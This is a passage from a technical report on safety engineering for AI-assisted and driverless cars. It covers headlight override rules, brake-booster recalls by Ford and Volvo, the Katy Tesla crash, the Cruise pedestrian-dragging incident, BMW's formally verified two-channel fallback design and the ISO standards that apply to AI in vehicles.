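Suppose a designer gives the car a light switch with two positions, Auto and On, and wires it directly to the lighting ECU. The assistant can still send requests over the network, but the lighting ECU applies four rules:

1. If the switch is at On, the dipped headlights are on, whatever any other computer requests.
2. If the switch is at Auto, the headlights come on in the dark. The ECU accepts a request to turn them off only if the car is in Park and its speed is zero.
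3. If the speed or gear signal is missing, the ECU assumes that the car is moving.
4. The ECU accepts every request to turn the headlights on.

In a repeat of the Z20 incident, the assistant misunderstands the sentence and requests that all lights be turned off. The reading lights go out, but the lighting ECU rejects the headlight request because the car is in Drive. The driver may never learn that the assistant made a mistake.

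| Fault | Effect of the rules | Use of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misunderstands a command | The headlights stay on | Not needed |
| The speed signal disappears | The headlights stay on | Not needed |
| The light sensor reports daylight at night | The headlights go out, since the rules rely on the sensor | The driver turns it to On |
| The assistant stops responding | None | Works normally |
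| The lighting ECU fails | None | None, because the switch depends on the same ECU |

The rules prevent the Z20's failure before the road goes dark, which a switch alone can't do. The switch covers errors that the rules can't detect. Neither helps if the lighting ECU fails, which is a common-cause failure. To cover that case, the designer needs a circuit that turns on the dipped headlights when the ECU's signal stops, much as the spring in an electronic throttle closes the valve. A power loss would disable that circuit too, so each headlamp should have its own fuse.

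This monitor is much easier to build than one for an AI steering command, because "on" is a safe default for dipped headlights in nearly every situation and the ECU needs no knowledge of the road. The driver's override is also simpler than the overrides for brakes and steering, which section 9 covers.

Both parts of the design exist in production cars. Volvo tells EX30 owners that they can turn the lights off only when the car is parked, and that automatic mode returns when they start driving. A Polestar manual shows a rotating ring on the left-hand stalk with a position for dipped headlights, even though the driver can also control the lights from the central display.

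### Physical controls in Euro NCAP's tests and China's draft standard

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has awarded points for physical controls. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a "direct physical input" as one that moves mechanically, that the driver can find by touch with little or no need to look away from the road, and that the driver can feel working. Some inputs without moving parts can also qualify if they respond just as reliably, for instance to a gloved hand.

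The list of functions in Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025) covers the indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency call, horn, front and rear wipers, full beam and the speed settings of driver assistance, but not an ordinary switch for dipped headlights. The full-beam control must be on the steering wheel or just behind it on the left, so a car that meets the criteria would at least have a control like the one in the Z20 owners' workaround.

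The procedure would probably not have exposed the Z20's fault. Testers assess the controls with the car standing still unless a function requires driving, and their spoken test phrases cover only the radio, music, phone calls and navigation. They also ignore shortcuts that owners set up themselves, and XPeng's cars allowed the headlight command through such a shortcut. The tests measure how easily a driver can operate the car, so checking for commands that the car should refuse would require a separate test.

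The incentive is modest as well. Driving controls account for 2.5 of the 30 points for driver engagement. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* presents physical controls as necessary for a top rating, but Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026* says a car can still earn five stars without them, though it is harder. The ratings are also voluntary, so a carmaker can legally sell a car that scores no points for its controls.

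On 12 February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard that would ban gear selection by touchscreen alone and require separate physical controls for several essential functions, according to the summary with Caixin's article. The draft was not a response to the Z20 crash, which happened 13 days later. Internet Info Agency lists indicators and wipers among the functions, but it calls the measures new regulations, while Caixin describes them as a draft. Neither account mentions headlights, so it is unclear whether the draft covers them. If it does, drivers would have a physical switch to restore the lights, but a voice assistant could still turn them off at speed unless the standard also limited what the assistant may control.

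## Brake recalls and the limits of driver override

The light switch in section 8 lets a driver undo an assistant's mistake without going through the assistant. For a mistake that involves speed, the equivalent control is the brake pedal. But many new cars use an electric motor and software to help turn pressure on the pedal into braking, and a fault there can weaken or remove the driver's braking. Volvo and Ford both recalled cars in the US for such faults in 2025. The defects affected the driver's main way of stopping a faulty AI command, though neither recall is evidence that such a command occurred. In a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in 2026, by contrast, the override worked, and the car responded to an accelerator signal of 100% and hit a house.

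### From the pedal to the brakes

In a conventional car, the pedal pushes a piston in the master cylinder, which forces fluid through pipes to the brakes. The pipes form two separate circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. A booster uses vacuum from the engine to add to the driver's force. According to *Brakes*, a page from a Volvo owner's manual, the booster helps only while the engine is running, and without it the driver has to press considerably harder.

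According to Automotive Dive, an electronic brake booster uses an electric motor instead of a vacuum. The motor can also push the piston when nobody is touching the pedal, so an AI system can use it to brake. The pedal is still mechanically linked to the piston, but if the motor stops, the driver's foot must produce all the pressure. If a booster multiplies the driver's force by five, a firm stop that takes 100 newtons with the booster takes 500 without it, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. A driver who can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² needs 129 metres instead of 48 to stop from 100 km/h.

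In a brake-by-wire system, sensors normally measure how far the driver presses the pedal, a computer calculates the brake pressure and a motor produces it. Valves keep the pedal's fluid from reaching the brakes, so the driver's foot puts no pressure on the brakes, and a simulator imitates the usual pedal resistance. Continental's *MK C2* combines the master cylinder, booster and control systems in one module of this kind. If the module loses power, the valves return to a position that reconnects the pedal to the brakes. Volvo's *Foot brake*, from the manual for the XC90 plug-in hybrid, states that the pedal goes down further and needs a harder push when the brake-by-wire system is not working.

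Other brake designs use an electric motor at each wheel instead of fluid. If the power fails completely, pressing the pedal will not stop the car, however hard the driver presses.

| Design | After a power failure | After a software error |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum booster | The pedal works, but needs more force once the stored vacuum runs out | The pedal works; anti-lock braking may not |
| Electronic booster with a mechanical link | The pedal works, but needs more force | The boost can disappear, but the link remains |
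| Brake-by-wire with hydraulic backup | The valves reconnect the pedal, which needs more force | The pedal can stay disconnected if the system doesn't detect the error |
| Brake-by-wire without fluid | No braking, unless a second supply takes over | No braking, unless a second controller without the same error takes over |

Steering is similar. Most cars have a shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels, with an electric motor that adds force. If the motor loses power, the driver can still steer with more effort, and if an AI system sends the motor a faulty command, the driver can overpower it. Steer-by-wire removes the shaft. Sensors read the steering wheel and a motor turns the front wheels, so designers have to duplicate the sensors, motors, computers and power supplies. The driver can't override the AI by force, because software determines how much weight each steering request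 gets. Becker studied both kinds of steering for NHTSA and describes them as foundational systems on which the safety of driver assistance partly depends.

### Ford's brake booster

Ford recalled 312,120 vehicles in July 2025, most of them F-150 pickups, because the motor in the brake booster could shut down. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025), Ford traced the problem to brief voltage disturbances, which it called normal but infrequent. When the voltage drops and recovers, the current through the motor can surge briefly. A monitor in the booster then registers an over-current and shuts the motor down. The boost doesn't return until the driver has switched the vehicle off and the module has gone through a sleep cycle.

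The electrical disturbance starts the failure, but the monitor's response turns a momentary surge into a lasting loss of assistance. This is the kind of false alarm that the E-Gas guidelines in section 2 are meant to prevent by confirming a fault before reacting to it. Ford fixed this with new software that keeps the boost available during such disturbances. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026), 223,875 vehicles had received it as of the last quarter of 2025.

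The driver can still brake, but the pedal travels further and the car takes longer to stop. When the failure happens, warning lights, messages and a sound alert the driver. Ford knew of 37 warranty claims and one alleged low-speed crash, with no injuries. It estimated that 1% of the recalled vehicles, or about 3,100, had the defect.

Ford also said that the fault can occur while a driver-assistance feature is in use, and that losing boost while the feature is requesting braking can increase the risk of a crash. The mechanical link is of little use then because nobody's foot is on the pedal. If adaptive cruise control is slowing the car for a queue when the motor stops, the driver has to notice, move a foot to the brake and press unusually hard. Ford doesn't explain in the filing whether another part of the brake system could carry out the request, but the warning lights for stability control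 and anti-lock braking also come on.

If the AI computer shared a power supply with the booster, the same voltage drop could also cause a wrong command. This would be a common-cause failure like the one in section 1. Ford reported no such failure.

Ford says vehicles with the fault still comply with the federal brake standards. This is not so surprising, because NHTSA's standard for passenger cars includes a test with the power assistance not working. That test shows whether a person can stop the car by pressing the pedal, but not whether a driver assistance system could stop it.

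A second Ford recall, in December 2025, had a hardware cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823* (2025), Ford described variations in the manufacture of a chip inside the booster. Pairs of resistors differed more than usual, though still within the specification, and at certain motor speeds the mismatch could make the booster enter its fail-safe mode unnecessarily. The driver's foot then works the front brakes without boost, while the electric parking brakes add some braking at the rear. The recall covered 679 vehicles, and Ford knew of no crashes. New software could not repair the chips, so dealers had to replace the boosters.

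### Volvo's downhill brake failure

Volvo's defect was rarer in daily driving but much worse, because pressing the brake pedal could produce no brake pressure. It affected plug-in hybrids in "B" mode and electric cars in One Pedal Drive. In these modes, releasing the accelerator slows the car through regenerative braking, which uses the electric motor as a generator. A driver can therefore descend a long hill without touching the brake pedal.

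In the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), dated 12 June, Volvo warned that the brakes could fail after at least 1 minute 40 seconds of such coasting, and that pressing the pedal in this state "may remove braking functionality entirely". Twelve days later, Volvo amended the report, shortening the time to 1 minute 30 seconds and cutting the number of vehicles from 14,014 to 11,469. It knew of three crashes, none with injuries. The driver gets no warning before the fault, and the "brake support functions" are also affected, so automatic braking may be no substitute for the pedal.

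The cause was a software error in the brake control module, which NHTSA traced to Volvo's remedy for an earlier recall over rear-view cameras. *A Steep Mountain Drive, a Brake Failure and a Volvo Recall* (Felton, 2025) reported that the earlier recall covered about 400,000 vehicles and involved several software updates. To find the error, testers would have had to coast downhill in the right mode for a minute and a half without braking, which they would have little reason to try after a camera repair.

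One owner met those conditions within hours of the update. Carscoops' *My Volvo Lost Brakes And Crashed After Software Update* describes how an XC90 began gaining speed on a steep, narrow road in California on 13 May 2025. The car's recorder showed that the driver was pressing the brake and not the accelerator throughout the last five seconds before impact, yet the speed kept rising. The driver steered into the hillside to avoid the drop on the other side. The brakes then worked again and the car stopped. Volvo confirmed that the car's data matched the recall conditions.

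Volvo has not published an explanation of why the hydraulic backup didn't help. A likely explanation is that the backup takes over only when the brake-by-wire system loses power or detects its own failure, and here the module was running and had detected no failure. The valves would have stayed closed, and the driver's foot would have pressed only against the simulator.

This error should be easier to catch than a wrong AI steering command, because the module can check the brake pressure against the driver's pedal press. If the pedal sensor registers a firm press and the pressure sensor still registers nothing a tenth of a second later, a simple monitor could open the valves. At 50 km/h the car would travel 1.4 metres in that time. The monitor would have to be independent of the faulty software, for the reasons Toyota's throttle illustrates in section 3.

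Volvo's remedy was a further update, version 3.6.4, which owners could download or have a dealer install, according to Volvo's *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025). About 1,000 cars still lacked it on 15 July. NHTSA reported that Volvo had advised owners not to drive their cars until the update was installed, but in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall* (2025), Volvo told them only to avoid the two driving modes.

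| | Volvo, June 2025 | Ford, July 2025 | Ford, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | At least 90 seconds of coasting downhill in B mode or One Pedal Drive | A brief voltage drop and recovery | Chip variations, under certain operating conditions |
| Vehicles recalled | 11,469 | 312,120 | 679 |
| Estimated share with the defect | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Braking left to the driver | None from the pedal while the fault lasts | The pedal without boost | The pedal without boost at the front, parking brakes at the rear |
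| Known crashes | Three, no injuries | One alleged, no injuries | None |
| Remedy | New software | New software | New booster |

### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicated that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

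According to court documents cited in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the car reached 73 mph within about six seconds, nobody pressed the brake, and investigators found no mechanical problem. A car has about six times as much kinetic energy at 73 mph as at 30 mph.

So the driver's command overrode the AI's, as Tesla intended. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concludes that the finding clears Tesla's software in this crash. That goes further than the NTSB, which, as Covering Katy News points out, has not determined the probable cause. It is also unclear whether the system kept steering after the driver took control of the speed. If it did, the software had to steer at a speed set by the driver.

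Nobody has established why the driver pressed the pedal. He told investigators that he had passed out, but medical tests showed no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which might suggest that he pressed it deliberately. Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026) calls a pedal error the most plausible explanation. On this theory, the car did something unexpected, and the driver, whose feet were not over the pedals, hit the wrong one and kept pressing in panic. Pedal errors are known to happen this way, and supervising a car that normally drives itself could well make them more likely. But no published evidence shows that the system did anything that needed correcting, and investigators found that it had completed several delivery trips that day without trouble.

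Philip Koopman, who testified against Toyota, is sceptical of pedal-error explanations in general. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *The Ultimate Gaslight*, he objects that manufacturers have blamed drivers for decades. The data from Katy record the pedal's electrical signal rather than the driver's foot, so a sensor fault is possible in principle, though no investigator has reported signs of one.

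### Should the car always obey?

In a Level 2 car, the driver is often the only check that doesn't depend on the AI's sensors. If the car in section 1 ignored the accelerator whenever it detected an obstacle, the driver could not use that pedal to cancel the braking for the phantom lorry. On a motorway, two more seconds of full braking would slow the car by another 58 km/h.

The Volvo crash is a similar reason for caution about letting software refuse a driver's steering. The driver deliberately left the road and hit a hillside to avoid a cliff. Software designed to refuse steering towards an obstacle might well have refused to steer into the hillside.

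One reason to limit driver override is that drivers can make mistakes or lose consciousness. Another is that other people, like Avila, never agreed to rely on the driver's judgment. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) compares Katy with a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a driver using Tesla's older Autopilot also had a foot on the accelerator. The car had detected that it was reaching the edge of the drivable space, but it did not alert the driver or brake. A jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility, and Tesla has appealed. In a comment on the article, a reader sensibly argues that pressing the accelerator to the floor is active control, so the inquiry should start with the driver but also consider whether the car should have cut power once it left the road.

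Obeying a mistaken brake press usually causes some delay and a risk of a collision from behind, whereas obeying a mistaken accelerator press adds energy to any crash that follows. This favours giving the brake almost unconditional authority and attaching conditions to the accelerator. The brake override from section 3 follows that principle, but it would not have helped in Katy because the driver never braked.

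Some limits don't depend on detecting obstacles, so false detections can't trigger them. Many automatic cars won't shift out of Park unless the driver is pressing the brake, a rule carmakers introduced in the 1980s to prevent pedal errors. Under a similar rule, a driver-assistance system could stop adding power at, say, 45 mph in a 30 mph street until the driver releases the accelerator and presses it again. A driver who wants to go faster can do that in a second, but one who is panicking or unconscious probably won't. Toyota's brake echo check failed because frightened drivers don't lift their feet, and this rule would make use of that same behavior.

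With a cap of 45 mph, the car in Katy would have hit the house with about 38% of the energy it had at 73 mph. The cap depends on knowing the speed limit, so if the system wrongly placed the car on a side street, the car could stop accelerating while joining a motorway. That hazard is real but smaller than false emergency braking, and the driver could lift the cap with a second press. Section 11 covers whether such a cap would be compatible with the legal requirements for driver override.

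The case for always obeying the brake pedal is weakest in a driverless car. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that NHTSA regards a brake pedal in a fully autonomous robotaxi as a hazard, because an occupant who pressed it, accidentally or deliberately, could override or disrupt the driving system. Tesla's Cybercab has neither pedals nor a steering wheel, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Without a pedal, occupants can't interfere with the system this way, but they also lose the backup that Ford's drivers still had when their brake boosters shut down.

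## Stopping without a driver: the Cruise crash and BMW's two-channel design

A robotaxi without pedals has to reach a safe state on its own. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

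Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and filed the results with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. But the car incorrectly identified where it had hit the pedestrian, its map contained an error, and Cruise had designed it to move again after some collisions without human approval. The anomalous command was to pull over, which Cruise had intended as a safety measure.

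### The Cruise car's two stops

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing against her signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
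| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her and registers a side collision | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheels | Not published |
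| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the car had to request the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid her completely, and that is when she landed in its lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, therefore argues that the laws of physics allowed the car to stop in time, but this is true only for a computer that reacts instantly.

His argument about the preceding seconds is stronger. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, and the car's camera recorded the impact. But the software did not consider where she might go if they collided. The car had also accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its own lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too, but accepts that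 the car's lack of anticipation contributed.

### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed. Some collisions triggered an emergency stop. Others, including this one as the software classified it, triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before stopping.

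The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it, and chose to pull over.

The software had also stopped reliably classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to the response. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a person, yet it still let the car move.

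The pull-over was unnecessary because the car had already stopped in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position.

None of the usual barriers would have helped. The lockstep processors described in section 4 would all have computed the same wrong response, and a limit on speed or acceleration would hardly have blocked a manoeuvre at 7.7 mph. No independent monitor checked the command, which came from the part of the system responsible for making the car safe after a collision.

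A check designed to detect mechanical problems ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, and the software entered a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a detected malfunction. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them.

Exponent writes that the degraded state triggered an immediate stop, while Koopman reads Cruise's definitions as calling for a gradual one. The timing supports Koopman's reading, because the car took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, and full braking would have stopped it in less than half a second. Koopman also notes that without this check the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

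### Waiting for a person to look

The Cruise car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, as described in section 1. Koopman objects that the name is too strong, because a stopped car can meet the definition without its risk being as low as possible. By that definition, the Cruise car had arguably reached a minimal risk condition 1.78 seconds after the impact, and then left it to try to reach a better one.

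Koopman recommends that the car wait for remote staff before moving after a collision. Cruise's remote operators in Arizona had video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. One of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. If the car had waited ten seconds after its first stop, the operators would have had at least six seconds to review the video and keep it stopped.

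Waiting is the better default whenever the car may have hit a person, because on a street with a 25 mph limit, blocking a lane for a few minutes does much less harm than driving over someone trapped under the car. Waiting still has drawbacks, since a remote connection can fail and stalled Cruise cars had already blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents encouraged the company to clear the road quickly. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) says that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

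### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems. Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

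The remedy was new collision detection software, which Cruise said would have kept the car stationary after it hit the pedestrian. Cruise did not explain in the filing whether the new software locates impacts more accurately or keeps the car stopped after more kinds of collision. The second change would be more robust, because it would still work when the software gets the location of the impact wrong. Cruise also did not mention the map error in the filing, and in the published version of Exponent's report it blacked out most of the details of how the car detects a collision and where it may pull over.

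Cruise's lawyers found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, but nobody pointed it out to NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles in those meetings. Cruise relied on a video of the crash to show the dragging, and connection problems may have kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

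### Two Teslas stopped on motorways

Remaining stationary is much more dangerous on a motorway. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) describes a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on the night of 6 October 2025. According to Gizmodo, a lorry clipped the car while trying to avoid it. The 43-year-old driver died, and state troopers could not explain why the car had stopped.

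A second Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025. A pickup truck hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*). Lambert matched both crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA, each of which listed driver assistance as "verified engaged" and the car's speed as zero.

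The type of road matters because vehicles need much more distance to stop at higher speeds. According to Exponent, drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. By a rough calculation, a lorry driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 157 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only about 40 metres from 25 mph, the speed limit where the Cruise car stopped.

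The two crashes show that a stationary car in a live lane can be deadly, but they don't show that Tesla's software commanded a stop. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla blacked out the description of events, the software version and the entry on the system's operating area in both reports. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there or stopped because the driver did not respond to warnings, or the car may have broken down.

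Even "engaged" may not mean that the system was on at the moment of impact. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* says the system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. A car braking at only 1 m/s² can stop from 65 mph in that time, so a driver could have switched the system off and stopped the car manually.

Europe may not provide more data either. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026 and, according to Popa, sealed its safety review at the company's request. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an ongoing investigation has since identified three more fatal US crashes in which federal records, again redacted, list Tesla's driver assistance as engaged.

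### BMW's two channels

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes BMW's fail-operational design for when a car can't safely stop where it is. The design has two channels, each able to drive the car. BMW was already testing the system on roads at the time and intended it for Level 3, where the driver may need some time to take over.

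The nominal channel has sensors, a computer that decides how to drive and another that controls the car's motion. The fallback channel has separate sensors and a single computer for both jobs. Each channel has brakes and power steering, and BMW used more than one power supply and several communication networks so that one electrical failure would not disable everything. Only the nominal channel controls the drive motor or engine, because losing propulsion is much less dangerous than losing steering. The smaller fallback channel has a role similar to that of the simpler controller in the Simplex architecture from section 6.

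| Mode | Example of a failure that leads to it | What drives the car |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | The nominal channel, with the fallback on standby |
| Fallback 1 | The fallback channel loses power | The nominal channel |
| Fallback 2 | A nominal computer fails | The fallback computer, using the primary brakes and steering |
| Fallback 3 | The primary steering fails | The fallback channel |

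BMW's arbitration has to choose the right mode within 200 milliseconds of a failure and is rated ASIL D. Driving on the fallback channel needs only ASIL B, because the car must begin slowing down after the switch, which limits the risk.

Seven units (three computers, two brake systems and two steering systems) make the choice together, without a central computer. Each runs a small program with four main states, called "init", "ready", "active" and "passive". A unit that passes its start-up tests becomes ready. When automated driving begins, the nominal units become active and the fallback units stay ready. A unit that detects its own failure becomes passive, and the others read its state over the network and change their own states accordingly.

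This arrangement avoids a single arbiter whose failure could disable both channels. But it works only if all seven units make compatible decisions, even when some have missed a message.

### One computer fails in a bend

Suppose the nominal motion-control computer loses power while the car is following the bend from section 2 at 100 km/h. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) explains that when a unit goes silent, the others keep using its last state for 30 milliseconds before treating the unit as failed, so that a few lost messages don't cause a switch. The 40- and 50-millisecond steps below are assumptions for illustration.

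| Time after the failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The computer falls silent, but the others still treat it as active |
| 30 ms | The other units conclude that it has failed |
| 40 ms | The remaining nominal computer becomes passive |
| 50 ms | The fallback computer becomes active and takes over the primary brakes and steering |
| By 200 ms | The fallback must be in control |

If the car continued straight for 200 milliseconds, it would drift only about 6 centimetres from its path (½ × 3 × 0.2²). The car in section 2 had 0.77 seconds before it reached the edge of its lane, so the fallback computer has time to steer it back.

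The car then prompts the driver to take over. If nobody does within a set time, it carries out an emergency manoeuvre such as slowing down. In a car with no driver, the fallback channel would have to find a safe place to stop, and a second failure on the way could leave the car with no working channel. For example, if the primary steering and the fallback channel's power supply both fail, the car cannot operate in any of the four modes.

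The switch also depends on a unit detecting its own fault or going silent. If the nominal computer steers towards a lane that doesn't exist but detects no fault, it still reports that it is active and healthy, so the fallback stays on standby. For the same reason, BMW's arbitration would not have helped with the Cruise car's misjudgment.

### What the formal checks found

With so many combinations of failures, testing them all on a road is impractical. Schmid and colleagues instead used model checking, in which a program explores the possible sequences of events in a mathematical model and searches for any that break a rule. Their main rules were:

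- Automated driving starts only if every unit is ready.
- After a failure, the correct mode becomes active in time and stays active.
- The car never switches back and forth between modes.
- Two modes are never active at once.
- The system switches off when the driver asks it to.

They checked 48 single failures and 2,256 pairs of failures. The order of a pair can matter because the system may, for example, respond with emergency braking only if the failures happen in a certain order.

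The checks found one error. If a communication network recovered from a fault at a particular moment, two modes could become active together. Schmid and colleagues call the failure theoretical and don't publish the sequence of events. In one plausible sequence, the fallback units stop receiving messages and take over, while the nominal units, which have detected no problem, carry on. When the network recovered, both channels would be sending commands, much like the two brake systems in Uber's car in section 5. An engineer going through failures one by one would probably miss this, because each unit follows its own rules correctly.

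Another design, from the chipmaker NXP, had a different timing error. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, found that the system could lock up when one safety computer tried to change modes over a network already full of fault reports. The model passed every check when the network could hold one or two waiting messages. The error appeared only when they raised the limit to three, and the checking program took more than ten days to find it. They fixed the design, but the error shows how much a proof can depend on a small detail of the model.

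### What the proof leaves out

In BMW's model, all the units update together every 10 milliseconds, but the computers in a real car are never perfectly synchronized. Fritzsch and colleagues acknowledge that the checks could therefore miss faults that depend on the order in which units act. This is a serious limitation, because the one error the checks found depended on timing.

They also limited each check to 70 steps, or 0.7 seconds of operation, including 0.15 seconds of startup. Without a limit, some checks ran for hours or used up the computer's memory. They reasoned that the system settles soon after a failure, so later errors are unlikely, but they conceded that the limit could make the results unsound. Each failure also occurs only once per check, so the proof doesn't cover a loose connector that cuts out repeatedly.

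The model treats damaged messages as missing, on the assumption that the car's checksums catch all of them. It also leaves out most combinations of three or more failures, which ISO 26262 normally allows engineers to disregard. Fu and colleagues make stronger assumptions in the NXP model, namely that the system detects every fault and that the power supply never fails.

The last resort in the NXP design is an emergency stop, in which the car brakes as hard as it can without using its sensors. Fu and colleagues assume that the car is safe as soon as it enters this mode. Their proof therefore shows that the car will brake when it should, but not that it will stop somewhere safe. Stopping may be unsafe on a motorway like the ones where the two Teslas were hit.

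### Why the channels must be independent

The numbers depend most on the assumption that the two channels don't fail for the same reason. Schmid and colleagues state that engineers must prevent such dependent failures, but the model checking doesn't test whether the engineers have succeeded.

Suppose each channel has a 0.00001 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

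0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too. With λ for the hourly failure rate and β for the shared part, the chance becomes

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)² = 0.02 × 0.00001 + (0.98 × 0.00001)² ≈ 0.0000002,

or two in ten million. That is 2,000 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the common causes.

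| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance per hour that both channels fail | Expected double failures a year in a million cars, each driving 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 4 |
| 2% | 2 in 10 million | 80 |

The 2% is an assumption, not a measurement of BMW's system. But the ASIL D limit for random hardware failures, described in section 2, is one per 100 million hours. With channels this reliable, designers could meet that limit only if common causes accounted for less than about 0.1% of failures.

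If better components made each channel fail a tenth as often, the total would still be twice the limit, because independent double failures would become 100 times rarer but common-cause failures only ten times rarer. Pulling over quickly after the first failure leaves less time for an unrelated second one, but it doesn't help if a single cause disables both channels at once.

Separate power supplies and networks remove some of these causes. Others are harder to remove, such as heavy rain that blinds both sets of sensors, a programming error copied into both computers, or a mistake in the arbitration rules that all seven units follow. Shared data can also make both channels fail together. In the Cruise car, a second channel using the same map would also have rejected the place where the car first stopped.

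## Safety standards for AI and vehicle rules on override

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it is of little use in a case like the Cruise crash. Three newer voluntary documents, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, also cover cars whose parts all work as specified but whose AI makes a wrong decision. Binding vehicle rules address some of the same issues and determine when a driver can overrule the system. Those rules mostly specify results and let the carmaker decide whether to fit a separate device that can stop the car when the AI is wrong.

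### One missed pedestrian under three documents

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet night when a pedestrian steps into the road behind a large open umbrella. The camera's neural network was trained on very few such images and doesn't recognize the pedestrian. The car therefore doesn't brake, even though its computer, code and brakes all meet their specifications.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". In its terms, the network's weakness with umbrellas is a functional insufficiency, and the umbrella on a dark, wet road is the triggering condition that exposes it. Engineers look for such pairs so that they can improve the network, add a sensor that detects the umbrella as an obstacle, or keep the car off the road in heavy rain at night. The hard part is finding triggering conditions that nobody has anticipated, because engineers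 don't know to test for them.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI component. Engineers trace the missed pedestrian to a root cause, here a gap in the training data, and write safety requirements for the network and its data. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the document extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies of this kind and ISO 26262 for malfunctions. If a flipped bit in a weight had hidden the pedestrian, as in section 4, the provisions extending ISO 26262 would apply. The document also covers some systems that ISO 21448 doesn't, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

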